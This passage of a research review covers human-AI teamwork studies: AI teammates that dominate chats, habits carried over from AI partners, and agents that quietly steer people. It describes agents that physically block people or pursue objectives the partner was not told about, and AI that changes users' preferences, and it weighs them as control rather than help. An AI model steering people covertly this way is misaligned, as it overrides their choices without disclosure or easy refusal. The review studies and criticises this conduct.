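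Students also felt less valued in groups where the AI took up more of the conversation (r = −0.52). With 16 groups, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of this size runs from about −0.81 to −0.03, so the link could be strong or negligible. Graffius (2026) points out in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that the researchers never varied how much the AI talked, so they can't tell whether this made students feel less valued. He also notes that one small model with a fixed personality can't represent AI teammates in general.

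The researchers acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. Students in the AI groups had one human teammate and the others had two, and people may behave differently with fewer humans in the group, whatever the third member is. A fairer test would add groups with a quiet AI and groups with a third student told to talk a great deal. If the talkative student did as much harm as the AI, the problem would be one member dominating the group, not that member being an AI.

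Other studies of group chats partly support these findings. Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) found that a GPT-4 teammate dominated the planning in a detached way while people took on the social roles. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) also compared teams of two people and an AI with teams of three people, and found that members' word counts were less even in the AI teams. The AI often praised people's ideas, but people rarely praised the AI in return, and they directly acknowledged only each other. They may have accepted the AI's contributions without discussing them.

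In contrast, *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) found no significant effect on how much people contributed. The median was 10 messages per person without an AI, 12 with a supportive one and 11 with one that argued back, and people shared the conversation about equally in all three conditions. This conflicts with the finding that each student participated less, but not with the Irvine finding about responsiveness, since people can send just as many messages while responding less to each other. The AI's behaviour may explain the difference, because an AI that posts constantly leaves people less chance to contribute than one that takes turns.

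A machine can weaken cooperation between people without talking to them. Shirado and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, studied how people coordinate when their cars have automatic safety features. Drivers often rely on reciprocity, as when one gives way because the other did so last time. Automatic steering inhibited this reciprocity, and letting the drivers communicate didn't restore it, because they rarely communicated when automatic steering was present.

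Automatic braking had a different effect, and Shirado and colleagues think this is because it supports a driver's choice, whereas automatic steering replaces it. If a car swerves by itself, the other driver has no favour to return. Similarly, if a steering agent always arranges who does what in a shared kitchen, the two people working there could have fewer occasions to work it out between themselves.

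### Habits that outlast the machine

All these studies measured the AI's effect while it was still present. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) examined what people carry over from working with an AI into a later conversation without it. Participants answered customers' complaints using ChatGPT, which the researchers had set to be empathic for some and formal for others. Each participant then discussed the work face to face with another person.

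People who have done the same task use many of the same words anyway, such as "refund" or "delivery". Riedl and colleagues therefore counted only the reuse of words specific to the AI, and found that the AI's language carried over.

In a second experiment, teams of three or four people solved a problem with a voice assistant that varied in how helpful it was and how human it sounded. The assistant affected what the teams paid attention to, what words they used, how they understood the task and how close they felt. These effects appeared even when people didn't trust the AI, so a questionnaire about trust wouldn't reveal them.

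Picking up a word from one partner causes very little trouble with the next, since most people will understand "I hear your frustration" even if they would never write it themselves. But a habit of leaving onions at the left end of the counter could stop the new pair from making soup. Riedl and colleagues didn't measure whether people worked better or worse with a new partner, and their AI wasn't meant to change how people did the task.

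Research on co-adaptation, in which a person and a machine both learn as they work together, shows how such task habits form. Van Zoelen's *Human-Machine Co-Learning* (2025), a thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes studies with a robot controlled by a hidden person, a virtual agent that learned by trial and error, and a physical robot that learned the same way. Teams settled on one way of working, kept it for a while, then switched suddenly when something in the task changed; they rarely improved gradually. In the two studies with learning machines, this pattern appeared in both the person's behavior and what the machine had learned.

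Many of these patterns didn't last, possibly because the partners never discussed them. Van Zoelen therefore built an interface where people could write down a pattern that worked and share it with the machine. Teams that used it improved more over time than teams without it, although the advantage disappeared in more complex situations. People also rated the collaboration much more highly, but they began to direct the machine instead of adapting to it.

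A person could also show a written pattern to their next human partner, who would then know where to look for the onion, though these experiments didn't examine this use. Someone who has picked up a habit from a silent agent may not know they have it, and so may be unable to warn anyone about it.

### What happens with the next person

No published study appears to have steered people with one agent and then tested how well they worked with a new human partner. In the closest studies, Riedl and colleagues changed the partner but measured language rather than performance, and the table and corridor experiment changed the task but kept the same robot.

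The matching game from the beginning shows why a good habit may or may not carry over to the next partner. A pair earns 10 points a round if both use the good method, 6 if both use the familiar one and nothing if their methods differ. A machine has steered one person to the good method, and their new colleague knows only the familiar one. Suppose that after each mismatched round, each person has a one-in-four chance of changing to the other's method. If both change at once, they still don't match. On average, they will score nothing for 2.7 rounds, and are then equally likely to settle on either method.

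The last row of the table adds a case in which two machines have taught two people different methods that are equally good, as in the cross-play example:

| New pair | Expected points, 5 rounds | Expected points, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither person steered | 30 | 120 |
| One steered to the good method | 20.7 | 138.7 |
| Both steered to the same good method | 50 | 200 |
| Each steered to a different good method | 25.9 | 173.3 |

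Mixed pairs do worse than two unsteered people for the first 10 rounds and better after that, because half of the mixed pairs end up with the better method. If the colleague never changes, the steered person has to change back, and steering only hurts the pair. A test with one short session could make steering look harmful to the next partnership when it would help in the long run.

A version of the removal test described earlier could settle this. The comparison group would practise with another person instead of alone, because changing partners is disruptive even when no machine is involved. Everyone would then get a new human partner, and the researchers would record the score, the method each person used in every round, and how much the partners responded to each other.

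The results would also depend on how many people use the same agent. If every worker in a warehouse trains with the same robot, most new pairs will share its convention and may never notice that it came from a machine. Workers would have difficulty when they move to a warehouse with a different robot, or with none.

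## Whether people accept being steered, and when help becomes control

People may object to an agent that steers them even if it raises the team's score and teaches them something useful. Most research on acceptance involves machines that people direct or that openly take charge, so it provides only indirect evidence about quiet steering.

### Letting people set how their partner plays

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, let people decide how an Overcooked agent would behave. They trained the agent by self-play with a method they call behavior shaping. Besides the team reward of 1 point per soup, the agent gets a private reward, positive or negative, for each of three jobs:

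$$r = r_{\text{team}} + \omega_1 d + \omega_2 o + \omega_3 p$$

Here $d$, $o$ and $p$ equal 1 when the agent delivers a soup, puts an onion in a pot or plates a soup, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\omega$ change at random from game to game, and the agent can see them. If $\omega_1$ is −1, the agent gets 1 point when its partner delivers a soup and nothing when it delivers one itself, so it learns to leave deliveries to its partner. If $\omega_1$ is 1, the agent learns to deliver soups itself. After training, anyone can change how the agent plays by changing the three weights.

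The random weights also give the agent varied partners to practise with. In a first experiment, 59 people played with this agent, its weights all set to zero, and with an ordinary self-play agent. In four of the five kitchens, teams delivered significantly more soups with the new agent and people preferred it. The exception was Forced Coordination, where one cook does all three rewarded jobs and the other only passes supplies, so changing the weights adds little useful variety.

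In the second experiment, 116 people earned a bonus for each soup and played with three kinds of partner. With the controllable partner, they chose before each round whether to encourage, discourage or stay neutral about two kinds of work: adding onions, and plating and delivering. The fixed partner had random settings that people could see but not change. The hidden partner's settings were also random, but people couldn't see them. In each of two kitchens, participants played three rounds with each partner, then a tenth round with the partner of their choice.

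After each round they rated the partner on a 21-point scale. This table shows how many points each feature added, compared with the hidden partner and with the number of soups held equal:

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing fixed settings | 1.76 | 0.39 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Choosing the settings | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| One extra soup | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

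Choosing the settings therefore added about as much enjoyment as one extra soup. Seeing the settings without being able to change them made the partner more predictable but not clearly more enjoyable. The benefit of choosing also depended on whether the agent followed the settings. In the fitted model, the controllable partner loses its advantage over the fixed one if people rate both about five points below average for following their settings.

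Part of this benefit may come from having suitable settings, whoever picks them. To separate that from the effect of choosing, researchers could assign some people the settings they would have chosen.

When scores were equal, people were most likely to pick the controllable partner for the last round. It is less clear whether they would knowingly accept fewer soups in exchange for control. In three kitchens they tended to encourage one kind of work and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some indication that people value predictability over the score. But people had only three rounds to try nine combinations of settings, so many probably didn't know which scored best.

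### What people want besides points

People don't always prefer the partner that helps their team score highest. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), people and AI agents caught moving targets for a joint score. One of the five agents planned as if the person weren't there. When targets were scarce, its teams scored highest, yet people chose it in only 20% of comparisons with other agents. Neither the person's score nor the agent's clearly predicted which agent people chose. People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own and, when targets were scarce, agents that didn't take targets the person was already chasing.

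*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly weak link in Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards. Each of 241 people played with two of eight agents and rated their teamwork. The correlation between game score and rating was 0.35, or 0.20 excluding an agent that played at random. At 0.20, the score explained about 4% of the variation in ratings.

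Obvious mistakes seemed to matter more than their frequency would suggest. Players could click a button when their partner's last move looked questionable, and 43% of the clicks that followed an agent playing a card were for cards the agent should have known were unplayable. Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding a card known to be playable 1 percentage point more often would lower the teamwork rating by 9 points out of 35. But in tests with other agents, no agent except the random player did this more than about 0.5% of the time, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

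A problem for silent steering is that a good steering move can look like a mistake. A cook who leaves a plate on the counter and walks away, or stands in front of the onions, seems incompetent to someone who doesn't know the plan. Siu and colleagues warn that moves that help later but look poor at first may damage trust. They suggest either training agents to avoid such moves or explaining the moves in advance.

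### Handing decisions to a robot

People can be quite willing to give up control when they know they are doing so. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, had 24 people assemble a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. Each person tried three ways of dividing the work:

| Who assigned the tasks | Planning (seconds) | Assembly (seconds) |
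|---|---|---|
| The person assigned all of them | 315 | 582 |
| The person chose their own and the robot assigned the rest | 108 | 564 |
| The robot assigned all of them | 30 | 520 |

People were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks, though the researchers had expected them to prefer sharing the decisions. One participant said that planning for three workers "was a headache for me". Most of the time saved was planning time, and people might plan faster with practice.

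Not every participant agreed. One called it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers, and some wanted the robot to assign tasks but let people override it. The participants were students and young professionals in a single 90-minute session. Factory workers who had to take a robot's orders every day, and whose jobs might be at risk, could feel differently.

Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared working alone with two kinds of robot help. Eighteen people built a seven-layer brick tower from memory, with one brick for each layer out of reach. A reactive robot fetched bricks or named the next colour when asked. A proactive robot fetched the distant bricks without being asked and pointed out errors. People were fastest alone, but 12 of the 18 preferred the proactive robot, five the reactive one and one working alone. Those who chose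 the reactive robot said they wanted more control. Yet participants rated their feeling of control about the same in all three conditions, with averages between 5.8 and 6.2 out of 7.

In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (2016), Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues found much the same when people prepared food trays with a robot. Thirteen of 18 people ranked a proactive robot first, and 12 preferred to let the robot take the initiative. Arreghini and colleagues describe a later version of this work as showing that most people wanted to control when the robot stepped in. In the 2016 results, though, people preferred having that control only when the alternative was a robot that waited until they seemed stuck, which some called lazy or hesitant.

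*Impact of Robot Initiative on Human-Robot Collaboration* reports that participants preferred a robot that decided for itself when to help, even though they were more afraid of it. *Preferred Interaction Styles for Human-Robot Collaboration Vary Over Tasks* (2018) argues that preferences also depend on the task. In all these studies, the robot either helped with what the person was already doing or openly assigned tasks, and it never tried to change a person's plan without telling them.

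### Noticing, disliking and agreeing

Studies of steering often use one questionnaire about the partner to measure three separate things: whether people noticed the influence, disliked it, and would have agreed to it. Someone who never noticed the influence can't report disliking it, but might still object on finding out.

Suppose an agent steers 100 people, 30 notice, and 12 of those object. A survey would find that only 12% objected, but 40% of those who noticed the steering did. If the other 70 would react the same way, 40 of the 100 would object once informed. The true number could be lower, because people may be more likely to notice steering that is clumsy or annoying.

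Here is what researchers measured in some of the main cases:

| Case | Noticed the influence | Disliked the partner | Would have agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate and onions in Overcooked | No | No | No |
| Sheng and Paleja's Overcooked teams | No | Yes | No |
| Table-carrying robot | Partly, in written comments | Yes | No |
| Robot that moved towards its preferred handover place | Yes | Yes | No |
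| Robot that assigned Lego tasks | Openly in charge | Yes | Yes, after people tried it |

People can rate a partner highly on Sheng and Paleja's questionnaire without realising that it is trying to change how they play. Asking whether two agents seemed different doesn't show whether people realised they were being steered either. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), 77% of players noticed a difference between two agents when nobody could communicate, and 94% did when both sides could, but they could have done so without feeling that either agent had influenced them.

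People don't have to like a machine to be influenced by it. In their experiment with a voice assistant, Riedl and colleagues found that teams with an unhelpful assistant resisted its influence on the central parts of their task but still picked up its language on side issues. Of all participants, 77% didn't consider the assistant a member of the team. The researchers conclude that its influence was implicit rather than conscious.

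Gombolay and colleagues came closest to measuring agreement, because people knew what the robot decided and had tried the alternatives. In the brick-tower study, people also gave a preference after trying each option, but they didn't know that an operator was controlling the robot.

McDonald and Gonzalez's last round suggests a way to measure whether people agree to being steered. After a few games, researchers could show people what the agent had done and why, then let them choose between the same agent with its steering on or off. Researchers could also offer this choice to others who had read the explanation but not yet played, to find out whether people would agree beforehand.

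### The argument over quiet steering

The practical case for steering people through actions is that it doesn't interrupt them. The coach that advised players had to pause the game, and the table robot lost a time step whenever it spoke. Putting a plate on the counter takes almost no time, and it works for people who share no language with the agent or are too busy to listen. Human teammates also help this way without asking permission each time. If the person wants a higher team score, the agent is helping them get what they want.

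Mayer and colleagues' results weaken that last point, since people rejected the agent that ignored them even though they shared a score with it. They cared about their own part in the work as well as the shared score. Quiet steering also gives people less chance to refuse, because they can't object to influence they don't notice. As with the blocked onions, when people adjust without saying so, a mistaken agent gets no sign of its error.

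Making the agent announce every move would bring back the interruptions. A better compromise is to explain once, before the game, that the agent may leave things nearby or stand in the way to suggest a different job. This might make the steering less effective if people decided to resist it, but influence among teammates doesn't have to be secret to work. In the table task, open instructions changed more people's behaviour than silent pushing did.

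### Four tests for help and control

Four questions help to separate help from control: whose objective the influence serves, whether the agent discloses it, whether it respects a refusal, and whether the person would endorse it once informed. Here they are for three of the cases:

| | Placing a plate nearby | Blocking the onions | Refusing to turn the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose objective? | A team score with a bonus the player didn't know about | A team score with a bonus the player didn't know about | A clear view of the exit, which the researchers valued more highly |
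| Disclosed? | No | The obstacle is visible but the reason isn't | The disagreement is visible but the reason isn't |
| Refusal respected? | Yes, the person can ignore the plate | Only if the person can get round the agent | By the planning robot, but not by the fixed one |
| Endorsed once informed? | Probably, if the person wants the bonus | Not if they want onion soup | Probably, if they trust the reason |

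Some steering doesn't count as help because of the robot's objective, as with the simulated car that earned points for slowing drivers down. Sagheb and colleagues, who tested that car, warn that unregulated influence will harm the people around robots. But a robot with a good objective can still control people. The fixed table robot's objective was to improve the team's result, and its partner could finish only by complying.

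Disclosure can be partial. People could see that the table robot disagreed with them, but some thought it was malfunctioning. McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment, which used fixed settings, suggests that disclosure also does little for people who can't act on it.

Refusal has to be easy and effective. A person loses nothing by ignoring a plate, but to refuse a block, they have to push past or take a longer route. Hong and colleagues' agent was designed to stop blocking when its partner turned to the tomatoes, not when its partner objected. The table robot's planner usually gave way to people who held out, but only because it inferred that they were stubborn.

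Endorsement is the only one of the four that directly concerns what the person thinks of the influence. The same block could be welcome to a cook who didn't know about the bonus but not to one who likes onion soup. There is some evidence of endorsement for the table, since people were more likely to switch when the robot explained that it needed to see the door. But whether people endorse the steering can depend on when they are asked. Sagheb and colleagues point to work by Carroll and others on AI systems that change what their users want. A person might approve of the steering afterwards only because it had changed their preferences, so it is safer to ask beforehand as well.

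By these tests, the plate is the closest to help, provided the person cares about the score. The fixed table robot was exercising control, no matter how well it could see the door. Blocking the onions is harder to classify because the answer depends on what the cook wants and how easily they can get past. Of the four tests, respect for refusal protects people most against designers' mistakes, because it limits the harm even when designers have chosen the wrong objective or misjudged what people would endorse. But it protects only people who realise there is something to refuse, so some disclosure is also necessary.

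Carroll told Science News Explores that people have no good way to tell an AI which kinds of influence they accept. McDonald and Gonzalez's settings are a start, but they control which jobs the agent does, not how it may influence its partner. A steering agent could have similar settings that let people switch off each kind of influence, such as leaving objects nearby, blocking a path or giving instructions.
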